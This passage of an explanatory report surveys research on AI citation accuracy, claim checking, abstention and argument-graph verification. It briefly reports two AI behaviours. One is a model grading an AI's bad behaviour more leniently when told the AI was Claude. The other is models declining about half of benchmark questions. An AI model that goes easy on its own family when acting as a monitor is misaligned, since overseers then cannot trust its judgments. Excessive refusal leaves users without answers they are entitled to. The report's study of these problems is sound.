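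| The citation doesn't support the sentence | "The FDA approved it in December 2019", with a link to a real page about Ebola symptoms | No |

The date in the last row is right, and the model may well have read it on some other page. In the first two rows, the student can click the link, find exactly what the answer says, and still be misinformed. The usual measure of citation quality, the share of claims that their cited sources support, also misses these errors because it counts an outdated page or a mistaken blog as good support.

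### How often the cited page supports the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions. For each cited sentence, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
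|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Developers have since released newer models, so the exact percentages are out of date. The gap between the last two columns matters more, because a reader who clicks a link will usually find a real page on the right subject and may take that as confirmation of the claim, as physicians in the dermatology study seem to have done.

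When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mix up facts when combining too many pages. That is plausible, but they don't report how many claims each percentage is based on, and a report written after two searches probably contains few claims.

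The scoring probably understates support. It checks each sentence against one citation at a time, so a sentence that needs two pages to support it can fail on both. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the method also applies it to the uncited sentences before it, whether or not it was meant to cover them. A language model made the judgments, although the researchers adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand.

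Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from that benchmark, so the difference probably comes mainly from the systems and the scoring. On DRACO, a 2026 test based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. A figure for "citation accuracy" therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was scored.

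Hirsch and colleagues ran three leading open-source research agents on 20 questions and found that citations supported 58.7% of the claims in Nvidia's AI-Q reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. They then traced each faulty sentence to the step that introduced the error.

In AI-Q's reports, only about 31% of the errors were hallucinations, meaning sentences the model's input didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on a note that had none. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages. Most errors from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, were fabrications. It often attached a precise but invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

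Citation mistakes may be fairly easy to reduce. AI-Q's researcher model made mistakes in 71% of the sentences sampled from its notes, while only 4% of the excerpts copied from single pages had a problem. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the excerpts instead of the notes. In a separate test, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported claims from about 65% to 70% on a larger set of 50 questions, without making the reports worse. The standard errors are around 4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

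### Checking an answer claim by claim

Another approach is to let the model write its answer and then check it, which improved support in the tenancy-law test described earlier.

A claim checker splits an answer into single claims, finds evidence for each, and labels it as supported, contradicted or not settled. Suppose a chatbot writes: "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in December 2019. It takes two doses and protects people for at least ten years." The checker first has to replace "it" with "the vaccine", because a claim about "it" can't be looked up on its own. The result is three claims:

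| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in December 2019. | The FDA's announcement has the date 19 December 2019. | Supported |
| The vaccine takes two doses. | The announcement describes a single dose. | Contradicted |
| The vaccine protects people for at least ten years. | The prescribing information gives the duration of protection as unknown. | Not settled |

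The system can now correct the number of doses and either remove the claim about ten years or add a warning. It should not call that claim false, because the claim could be true.

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) built *HalluGuard*, a model for the labeling step. It takes one document and one claim, works through intermediate steps, and labels the claim "grounded" or "hallucinated", with a justification that cites the document. It has 4 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. But it has only two labels, so it would probably label both the two doses and the ten years "hallucinated". A student who saw that label wouldn't know whether the document contradicted the claim or just didn't mention it.

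On RAGTruth, a set of claims that people have compared with source documents, HalluGuard's results were:

| | Flagged by HalluGuard | Passed by HalluGuard |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported claims** | 984 | 282 |
| **Supported claims** | 1,396 | 13,649 |

It caught 77.7% of the unsupported claims and passed 90.7% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two shares, is about 84%, which matches that of MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter checker.

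Deleting every claim HalluGuard flagged would cut the share of unsupported claims from 7.8% to 2.0%, but it would remove 1,396 supported claims along with 984 unsupported ones. The checker is more useful to an editor, who could review the 2,380 flagged claims instead of all 16,311. Nearly six in ten of those flags would be false alarms, and the editor would miss the 282 unsupported claims that HalluGuard did not flag.

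HalluGuard did less well elsewhere. Its average balanced accuracy over the benchmark's 11 datasets was 75.7%, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o and only 1.9 points above the model it was built from. On questions written by experts it scored 60%, where random labels would score 50%. No model in the comparison reached 61% on that set, so the documents or the human labels may be unusually difficult. Turning off the intermediate steps cut HalluGuard's average to 67.6%.

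### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

A checker is much less useful if it misreads documents in the same way as the model it checks. Suppose a model writes 100 unsupported claims and a checker misses 22% of them at random, leaving 22. A second checker with the same miss rate would leave about 5 if its misses were independent of the first checker's.

Now suppose that 30 of the 100 claims come from a misreading all three models share, such as taking the European approval date for the American one. The first checker misses those 30 and about 15 of the other 70. The second misses the same 30 and about 3 of the remaining 15, so about 33 errors remain. A reader who sees that two checkers passed the claims will probably trust them more than they should.

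HalluGuard could have learned errors shared by the models that produced its training data. Llama 3.3 wrote the training claims, half of them supported and half not, and a larger Qwen model judged each one. Bergeron and colleagues kept an example only if that judgment matched the intended label and if Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2 both rated the larger model's response above a tiny model's. This removes many bad examples, but if the models all misread a document in the same way, the filter would keep the mistake and HalluGuard would learn it. The reported results don't show whether this happened, because they don't compare errors by related and unrelated models.

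Tests of citation quality carry the same risk. Hirsch and colleagues judged the reports with GPT-5 mini, which MS-Agent also uses to write its chapters. Human annotators agreed with the automatic verdict on 76% of 50 sentences, but all 50 came from another system, AI-Q.

A model's bias towards its own model family is a separate and seemingly small problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model graded bad behavior by an AI more leniently when told that the AI was Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. Developers can prevent this bias by hiding who wrote the text, but that doesn't stop the checker from sharing the writer's misreading.

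Asking one model the same question several times and looking for disagreement misses errors that the model repeats consistently, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* Checking the answer against a different kind of source, such as a database of approval dates or a person who knows the subject, is more likely to expose these errors.

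### How many errors does abstention avoid?

To make a system abstain, developers can either train the model to say "I don't know" or have a separate component withhold its answer when confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary right-or-wrong grading favors guessing, so training has to score abstention above a wrong answer. One training method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

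Abstention can look good simply because a model answers very few questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but it answers only 4.95% correctly, against 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence was highest.

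Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods that answer the same share of questions, *c*. They show that the error rate among the answers given is

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐₙₛ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) · *G*_dis

where *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. *G*ₐₙₛ is the net number of wrong answers that training turns into right ones, as a share of the answers given.

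For example, suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If it declines 30 questions, 24 of which it would have got wrong, it loses 6 correct answers, and 16 of its remaining 70 answers (23%) are wrong. If training also turns 5 of those 16 errors into correct answers, the error rate falls to 11 in 70 (16%), but this further drop isn't due to abstention.

Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a separate component that measured how much the original model's repeated answers differed in meaning. Both methods therefore gave up about 15 or 16 correct answers per 100 declined questions. A cruder component, which used only the model's token probabilities, gave up 41 per 100.

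TruthRL still had a lower error rate, but this was because it had also made the model's answers more accurate. So Zhang and colleagues trained a model purely for accuracy and added a separate confidence check. When this model answered the same share of questions, its average error rate was 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other abstention-training methods. The advantage over TruthRL was small and appeared in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The more practical benefit is that the confidence threshold can be adjusted without retraining the model, so a hospital could set a higher threshold than a quiz app.

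Researchers disagree about how well training alone can control abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between answering and abstaining. A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But Zhang and colleagues found that varying the reward in TruthRL barely changed the share of questions answered. The training methods may explain the difference.

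The table below shows results from three other tests. Some figures are calculated from the published ones, and only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Model or system | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | about 40% | about 4% |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 22% | about 23% |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | about 37% | about 6% |
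| KGHaluBench | Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |
| KGHaluBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B with its own confidence score | about 16% | about 5% | 80% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B with a trained selector | about 26% | about 4% | 69% |

The Gemini results, from Artificial Analysis, are the most encouraging for systems people use. Between two versions, wrong answers fell by about 18 per 100 questions and right answers by only one. But Google may have changed much else between versions, and if the newer model also knew more, that could have hidden some correct answers lost to abstention. The answer-twice test described earlier left Gemini 3 Pro otherwise unchanged and lost far more correct answers.

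Models can also abstain too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions. The paper recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that can't answer tells the user how to find reliable information. That would help a student more than "I don't know" alone, provided the model doesn't invent the sources it suggests.

For the TriviaQA results, Terven and colleagues trained a selector to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right. The system showed an answer only if its predicted probability of being right was above a threshold of 65% or 85%. The selector let through about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions than the model's own confidence score did, without letting through more wrong ones. Training the model itself to abstain gave no consistent gain.

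But the selector did badly on a second set of questions, NQ-Open. Terven and colleagues penalized errors more heavily at the higher threshold, much as Kalai and colleagues propose, and there the system would have scored higher by never answering. The automatic grading accepted only listed wordings, so it may have marked some valid answers wrong. Even so, a confidence threshold set on one kind of question may not work on the questions a school or hospital needs answered.

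These abstention tests show that abstaining can reduce false answers, but none of them measured how well the remaining answers were supported.

### Supported sentences and unsupported conclusions

A system could use all three safeguards and still write: "The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. Uganda declared an Ebola outbreak in September 2022. Hospitals there could therefore have protected their staff with the approved vaccine." Reliable sources support the first two sentences, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the outbreak involved Sudan virus and the vaccine protects only against the Zaire species.

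Retrieval could find accurate pages for both facts, and a confident model would have no reason to abstain. A claim checker would accept the first two sentences. It might flag the third, which is the conclusion, but a checker like HalluGuard compares a claim with one document at a time, and a page about the vaccine may not mention the outbreak. If the checker finds a page recommending the vaccine for health workers during Ebola outbreaks, it might accept the conclusion. Splitting the answer into separate claims also removes the word "therefore", so no step tests whether the facts justify the conclusion.

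The same gap appears when a question calls for judgment, like the earlier one about whether Acme is "doing well". Sarkar and colleagues warn that a "supported" label may even make matters worse by discouraging readers from asking how the source supports the claim.

In the Ugandan example, the missing step is an assumption that the vaccine works against the virus in that outbreak. A student could check that assumption in a minute, but only if the answer stated it.

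## Can laying out a model's argument expose claims without support?

The assumption that failed in the Ugandan example is what the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a warrant, the rule that makes a piece of evidence relevant to a conclusion. People often leave warrants unstated. In 1958, Toulmin divided practical arguments into six parts, including the warrant. Researchers now build systems that make a language model set out such parts separately, so that a user can inspect and correct each one.

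### Toulmin's six parts

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains the parts using a city's debate about bike lanes. The last column applies the parts to the Ebola example.

| Part | What it does | Bike lanes | Ebola vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Gives the conclusion | The city should add protected bike lanes. | Ugandan hospitals could have protected their staff in 2022 with the approved vaccine. |
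| Grounds | Offer evidence for the claim | Streets with protected lanes have fewer cyclist injuries. | The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, and Uganda declared an Ebola outbreak in 2022. |
| Warrant | Makes the evidence relevant | Safer infrastructure reduces cyclists' risk of a crash. | The vaccine works against the virus in that outbreak. |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | Safety studies and design guidelines | None |
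| Qualifier | Limits the claim's strength or scope | Especially on busy urban corridors | If enough doses were available |
| Rebuttal | Gives conditions in which the claim may fail | Where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access | If the outbreak involved a species the vaccine doesn't cover |

The warrant in the vaccine argument is faulty, and its lack of backing is a clue to the fault. If the argument were written as a paragraph, the word "therefore" would hide both problems.

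Dividing the argument this way also makes disagreements more precise. A council member could accept the injury figures but doubt the warrant, because the city may have built its protected lanes on streets that were already safer. Another could accept the argument only for busy corridors, which changes just the qualifier.

A warrant can also fail when the citation is real and on the right subject. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) describes someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model could answer yes and cite a real rule with a 30-day limit, but another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who got that answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

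Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out a way of labeling such faults on 18 sample answers they wrote themselves, so their paper doesn't show how often models make these faults.

### A graph that people and models can both edit

Vink and colleagues built GroundWork, a system that uses a model to extract the six parts from a set of documents and link them in a graph. The graph stays fixed during the analysis, and the user builds a separate working argument. Each entry in that argument is labeled with its source, its origin, and the user's judgment of it, such as confirmed, questioned or rejected.

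In GroundWork, the model can propose a change to the working argument, but the change takes effect only when a person accepts it through an operation called PROMOTE. In an ordinary chat, a new answer can silently drop a condition that an earlier one included. GroundWork instead marks the model's earlier summaries as out of date when the user's edits affect them.

Users can accept a suggestion without checking it, though, and a tired user could accept ten in ten seconds. No one has to approve what the model extracts from the documents, so the user still has to notice if the model misread a passage.

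In one scenario that Vink and colleagues worked through, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer immunotherapy helps patients when doctors add it to an existing treatment. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of evidence in favor and four against, but coloring them by source shows that 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. In the clinical trial, tumors responded in 36.0% of patients on the existing treatment alone and 27.7% of patients on the combination. Severe side effects rose from 11.5% to 21.7%.

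The case for the drug therefore depends on the warrant that good results in mice predict good results in people. None of the six papers in the collection states this, so GroundWork marks the warrant as inferred and shows no supporting passage. The researcher then narrows the claim to mice. Someone who had only counted the evidence would have accepted the claim for patients too.

The scenario shows what the tool can do for someone who knows how to use it and where to look. Vink and colleagues evaluated it with only four outside experts: a data analyst, a business executive, an attorney and an immunologist, all recruited through the researchers' professional networks. Each had one session of about an hour, with a guided walkthrough. The study didn't compare GroundWork with another tool or measure whether the experts caught more errors with it.

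The experts recognized the graph's parts from their own work, but they pointed out that such a graph doesn't show how much weight a piece of evidence should get. Two entries can have the same role in the graph and deserve very different levels of trust. The attorney gives a Supreme Court ruling more weight than lower courts' rulings, and the immunologist doesn't treat papers as established evidence before peer review.

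### How an argumentative language model reaches a verdict

GroundWork leaves the final judgment to its user. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents ArgLLM, a method that instead calculates a verdict from the arguments. The three-step method builds an argumentation framework, a formal graph of arguments linked by attack, and sometimes support, with rules for deciding which prevail.

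1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It can reply "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument.
2. The model scores each argument from 0 to 1. The score covers both the argument's accuracy and how well it supports or refutes the claim.
3. A fixed formula combines the scores into a strength for the claim. The system labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5, and false otherwise.

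In a deeper version, the model also writes one argument for and one against each of the first two arguments, which makes seven entries including the claim.

The formula is the DF-QuAD rule, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the arguments on one side. If their strengths are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the combined strength is

1 − (1 − *v*₁) · (1 − *v*₂) · … · (1 − *v*ₙ)

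or zero if there are no arguments on that side. Let *b* be the claim's starting score, *s* the combined strength of its supporters, and *a* that of its attackers. The claim's final strength is then

*b* + (1 − *b*) · (*s* − *a*) if *s* ≥ *a*

*b* − *b* · (*a* − *s*) if *a* > *s*

Suppose a student enters the claim that the Ebola vaccine protects people for at least ten years. The model's supporting argument cites a long-term trial and gets a score of 0.85. The attacking argument, which gets 0.70, is that the prescribing information lists the duration of protection as unknown. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575, so the system accepts it.

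The student then searches for the trial, finds that it doesn't exist, and cuts the supporter's score to 0.40. The strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35, and the system rejects the claim.

Contestability is a user's ability to challenge a step in the reasoning and have the conclusion change accordingly. A user can also tell an ordinary chatbot that a source doesn't exist, but the result is unpredictable. The chatbot might give the same verdict with a new reason, or abandon a correct answer because the user sounded sure.

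The student could also leave the score unchanged and add an attack of strength 0.90 on the supporter, such as "No trial with this title exists". The supporter's strength would fall from 0.85 to 0.085, and the claim's to about 0.19.

Freedman and colleagues prove that under the DF-QuAD rule, adding or strengthening an argument in a claim's favor can never lower the claim's strength, and adding or strengthening an argument against it can never raise it. In their example, a fallacious attack led the system to wrongly label a claim false. When a user cut the attack's score from 0.9 to 0.5, the label changed to true.

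The proof guarantees only the direction of a change. A user who is wrong can push a correct verdict the wrong way just as easily, and a correction may be too small to change the verdict at all. Freedman and colleagues also tested a version in which the model scores the claim itself before considering the arguments. If the vaccine claim had started at 0.8, the student's correction would have had less effect:

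| | Starting score 0.5 | Starting score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter at 0.85 | 0.575, accepted | 0.83, accepted |
| Supporter cut to 0.40 | 0.35, rejected | 0.56, accepted |

In the right-hand column, the claim survives mainly because the model treated it as true from the start, and the graph contains no reason for doing so.

Freedman and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation because the formula calculates the verdict from the graph alone. This is an advantage over a model's written reasoning, which may not have determined its answer. But the graph doesn't explain why the model gave one argument 0.85 and another 0.70. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared ways of estimating these scores and found that asking the model directly worked better than much more complex methods.

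### What the strength score leaves out

A strength above 0.5 means that the case for a claim outweighs the case against it, but the claim may still lack adequate support. If a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument with a score of 0.02 and no attacking arguments, it ends at 0.51, and the system labels it true even though a careful reader would call it unsubstantiated.

The label "false" can also mislead, because ArgLLM, like HalluGuard, has only two labels. It labeled the vaccine claim false, with a score of 0.35, even though how long protection lasts is unknown.

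The formula also treats arguments on the same side as independent. Two supporting arguments, each with a strength of 0.6, combine to 0.84. That makes sense if they come from separate studies, but not if both come from the same press release. The original ArgLLM avoids this problem because it allows only one argument on each side. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public web version that allows up to four. Users can change the scores with sliders, add arguments and upload documents they trust. The app limits the graph to two layers of arguments to avoid overloading users, but the paper reports no user testing.

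### Arguments built from retrieved documents

The basic ArgLLM generates its arguments without retrieving sources, so an argument may have no source for a user to check. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the argument graph from retrieved passages. A model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. It discards the irrelevant passages, then checks which of the rest support or contradict each other. Every passage starts with a score of 0.5.

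In one example, ArgRAG accepts the claim that coffee improves cognitive performance, with a strength of 0.67. If a user who has looked at the studies lowers the score of one supporting passage to 0.1 and raises that of the contradicting passage to 0.9, the claim's strength falls to 0.46 and the system rejects it. Until a user adjusts the scores, ArgRAG gives a travel blog the same initial weight as an FDA announcement.

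ArgRAG doesn't use DF-QuAD. Its rule, called quadratic energy, adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. If the result *E* is positive, the claim's strength is

*b* + (1 − *b*) · *E*² / (1 + *E*²)

and if *E* is negative, the strength falls below *b* in a corresponding way.

The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a claim is accepted. Take a claim that starts at 0.5, with two supporters at 0.5 and one attacker at 0.8, and no links among these arguments. Under DF-QuAD, the supporters combine to 0.75, which is less than 0.8, so the system rejects the claim. Under quadratic energy, they add up to 1.0, and the system accepts the claim with a final strength of 0.52. A user who sees only that final strength cannot tell that another reasonable formula would have reversed the verdict. *ARGORA* (2026), which describes a system that scores graphs built from a discussion,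 reports a similar effect in practice. Even when the graph stayed the same, the scoring rule affected whether the arguments corrected answers or made them worse.

### Corrections that carry over to other cases

When a user corrects an ArgLLM graph, the correction applies only to that claim, and the model may make the same mistake for the next user. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system that builds reusable graphs. The paper distinguishes local contestability, where a correction affects one case, from global contestability, where it also improves the results for other cases.

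ArgEval has been applied to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor. A model read four clinical guidelines and built a graph of arguments for each of nine treatments. Each argument has a condition, such as an age range. For a new patient, the model extracts the relevant facts from the case description. The system then removes every argument whose condition isn't met, and the DF-QuAD rule scores the rest.

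Some versions also used critical questions, which are standard questions that test whether an argument of a given type holds. For an argument that recommends a treatment, the questions were whether anything about the patient rules the treatment out, whether the guidelines show a net benefit, and whether a better alternative exists. These questions had no consistent effect. For the model gpt-oss-20b, they raised the share of recommendations that matched the reference labels from 69% to 80% when there was one layer of arguments, but lowered it from 85% to 70% when there were two layers.

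The test covered 360 invented patients, with reference labels from rules that an oncologist helped write and review. In one case, ArgEval ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. Dejl and colleagues adjusted several scores in the radiotherapy graph and reworded two descriptions so that the model would identify surgery as unsuitable for a tumor in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. These changes raised the match rate across all patients from 80.1% to 87.8%.

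The test made it unusually easy to get such a large gain from correcting one case. The invented patients had only three possible tumor locations, so a third of them had a tumor in the thalamus. Real patients vary far more. The researchers also made the corrections themselves, with the right answers available. The corrected system only narrowly beat the same model without any graph. Asked to score each treatment directly, that model matched 87.75% of the labels, against 87.84% for the corrected system. The corrected system also ranked the treatments slightly better, scoring 0.98 against 0.96 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

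However, the direct method used roughly ten times as many tokens, and it has no shared graph for a hospital to correct. But a mistaken correction to a shared graph would affect every later patient to whom it applies, so a hospital would need to decide who may edit the graph and to test each change on past cases.

### Are the verdicts accurate?

In the original experiments, ArgLLM was about as accurate as asking the model directly. On 500 claims based on common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini was right 78% of the time when it answered directly and 81% with ArgLLM. On 500 medical claims, the larger GPT-4o scored 85% directly and 83% with the best version of ArgLLM. These models are now outdated, but it still matters that the better versions let the model score the claim itself first. When the claim started with a neutral score instead, so that the verdict depended only on the arguments the user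 could see, GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical claims fell to 74–76%.

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested the approach in November 2026 with a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates and discussions. They also designed a method, Qnt-Arg, which builds arguments from each speaker's viewpoint and then applies a version of the DF-QuAD rule. The claim's starting score comes from a "decision model", which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

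| Method | Accuracy on debate questions |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one layer of arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.6% |
| Language model, answering directly | 74.4% |
| Decision model, answering directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers, with a neutral starting score | 74.75% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers, with the decision model's starting score | 78.4% |

ArgLLM did much worse than a direct answer. The comparison is a little unfair to ArgLLM because Han and colleagues gave its claims a neutral starting score, which was usually the weaker option in the original experiments. But Qnt-Arg also did much worse with a neutral starting score, beating the language model's direct answers by only about eight questions in 2,186. So most of Qnt-Arg's lead over those answers came from the decision model's starting score, and the graph contains no reasons for that score. Compared with the decision model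 alone, the arguments raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, or about 31 correct answers.

The arguments helped most when the decision model's confidence was low. When it was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 errors but introduced 33.

Another comparison by Han and colleagues supports Toulmin's distinction between grounds and warrants. Qnt-Arg scores an argument's validity and its connection to the claim separately, then multiplies the two scores. When the researchers merged them into one score, as ArgLLM does, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.7%. In the Ugandan example, the approval of the vaccine might get 0.95 for validity but 0.05 for its bearing on that outbreak. ArgLLM would give it a single score, which a student might see no reason to lower after confirming that the approval was real.

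None of these debate results shows how well the methods separate true claims from false ones. The questions are mostly about who prevailed: whether a reply changed someone's mind, which side gained more audience support, or whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court. In a debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, Qnt-Arg correctly predicted that the side in favor would gain more support. Two arguments that the opponents' emotional stories wouldn't win over undecided voters tipped the prediction. Those arguments are a good reason to expect the side in favor to win, but they have no bearing on whether sports should allow the drugs.

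The fact-checking results are more relevant. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, ArgRAG was right 62.3% of the time with ten retrieved passages, while the same language model was right 78.0% of the time when it read the passages and answered directly. ArgRAG also did worse than this ordinary retrieval method on the two other datasets Han and colleagues used.

Zhu and colleagues had reported the opposite. On claims about public health, ArgRAG reached 89.8% with GPT-4.1-mini, against 67.0% for ordinary retrieval. But ordinary retrieval was a weak baseline in that test, because the model scored 83.8% with no documents. In the AVeriTeC test, by contrast, retrieval raised the model's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.0%. ArgRAG may therefore help mainly when the retrieved passages would otherwise mislead the model. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also used different models and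 claims.

Han and colleagues' fact-checking method, Qlt-Arg, produced small gains. A decision model rates the credibility of each passage, and when two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. The language model then sees all the passages, their ratings and a list of those that survived, and writes the answer. In one example, the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article under it and a published correction attributed the tear to vomiting. The model answered yes with ordinary retrieval and correctly answered no with Qlt-Arg.

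A filtered version, which used the method only when at least one passage had lost to another, beat ordinary retrieval by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Han and colleagues chose this filter after analyzing results from the same datasets, so the gains may be overstated. With ten passages, all survived in 73–94% of questions, so the formal step usually made no difference. Qlt-Arg also lacks the guarantee that made ArgLLM attractive. Because the language model writes the final answer, correcting a credibility rating may not change the verdict accordingly.

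### What if the model invents the evidence?

The main objection to all these systems is that the same model that might invent a fact in an ordinary answer also writes the arguments, and often scores them. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, point out that systems like ArgLLM calculate verdicts from scores and links that nobody checks. If the evidence is invented, the verdict is unsupported even though the calculation is exact. It may even look more trustworthy, because the user sees arguments on both sides and a precise number.

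The original ArgLLM results give a rough measure of how often the scores mislead. With a neutral start and one argument on each side, the system accepts a claim if the supporting argument scores higher than the opposing one. GPT-4o got 74% of the medical claims right this way, so in about a quarter of cases it scored the argument on the wrong side at least as high as the one on the right side. The scores carry some information, since random verdicts would be right half the time. But GPT-4o did better when it answered directly.

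A second model could review the graph, but it can make mistakes too. Bąba and Chudziak took human-made argument graphs of 112 short texts and planted faults in them, such as missing fields and circular support. Their reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught nearly all of the faults. It also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict varied across three reviews of the same graph for 6.2% of the correct graphs. Some of its objections arose because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it, which would be a serious error in a system that adds up support and attack.

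Bąba and Chudziak recommend starting with exact checks, which an ordinary program can run in about a millisecond. It can confirm that every link leads to an existing entry, that no argument supports itself in a circle, and that each quoted statement appears in the source. The quotation check would catch every invented quotation if the source text is available, but it would miss a real quotation that doesn't support the claim, such as the 30-day appeal rule. They leave such judgments to models, and to people when the models can't settle the matter. Their experiment covered only faults in a graph's structure, so it doesn't show how well a reviewer would detect invented evidence.

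### Does the structure show people where to check?

Supporters of these systems can reply that the model doesn't have to be right if the structure helps a person find out where it is wrong. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, make this case for medicine. They propose that each argument should point to the passage it came from. A physician who knows that a drug is unsafe for a particular patient could then add that fact, and the system would recalculate its recommendation. (Rago also worked on ArgLLM.)

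A graph can also show which entry to check first. If the student removes the supporter from the vaccine claim, the claim's strength drops from 0.575 to 0.15 and the verdict changes. Removing the attacker raises the strength to 0.925 but leaves the verdict the same, so the supporter is the entry to check first. *ARGORA* uses small removals of this kind to identify fragile decisions. Because the method depends on the model's own scores, it can point to the wrong entry if those scores are badly wrong.

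How much a user can find depends on the type of fault:

| Fault | Can a user find it in the graph? |
|---|---|
| Invented source | Yes, if the entry names its source and the user looks it up |
| Real source that doesn't support the entry | Yes, if the user reads the passage and understands it |
| False assumption between evidence and claim | More easily if the graph has a place for warrants, as GroundWork does |
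| Missing counterargument | Only if the user already knows it or goes looking |
| Wrong strength score | Rarely, because there is no outside standard for what deserves 0.85 |

The reply is therefore strongest for invented sources, which people can also detect in an ordinary answer with citations. A graph mainly adds a place for the warrant and a way to see what follows if an entry is wrong. For missing counterarguments, the objection mostly stands. A model that lacks information about the different Ebola species won't write the rebuttal. A student might still find it by checking the warrant, but ArgLLM's graph doesn't require a warrant.

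People also have to check the argument, and earlier evidence suggests they may not do it well. In the study of rare blood diseases, seeing the model's reasoning didn't help physicians. In the dermatology study, physicians often gave up a correct answer when they believed that a cited passage supported the model's wrong one. A graph with an entry labeled "grounds" and a link to a real page could mislead them in the same way. Vink and colleagues warn users to examine a coherent structure rather than take it as evidence that the reasoning is sound.

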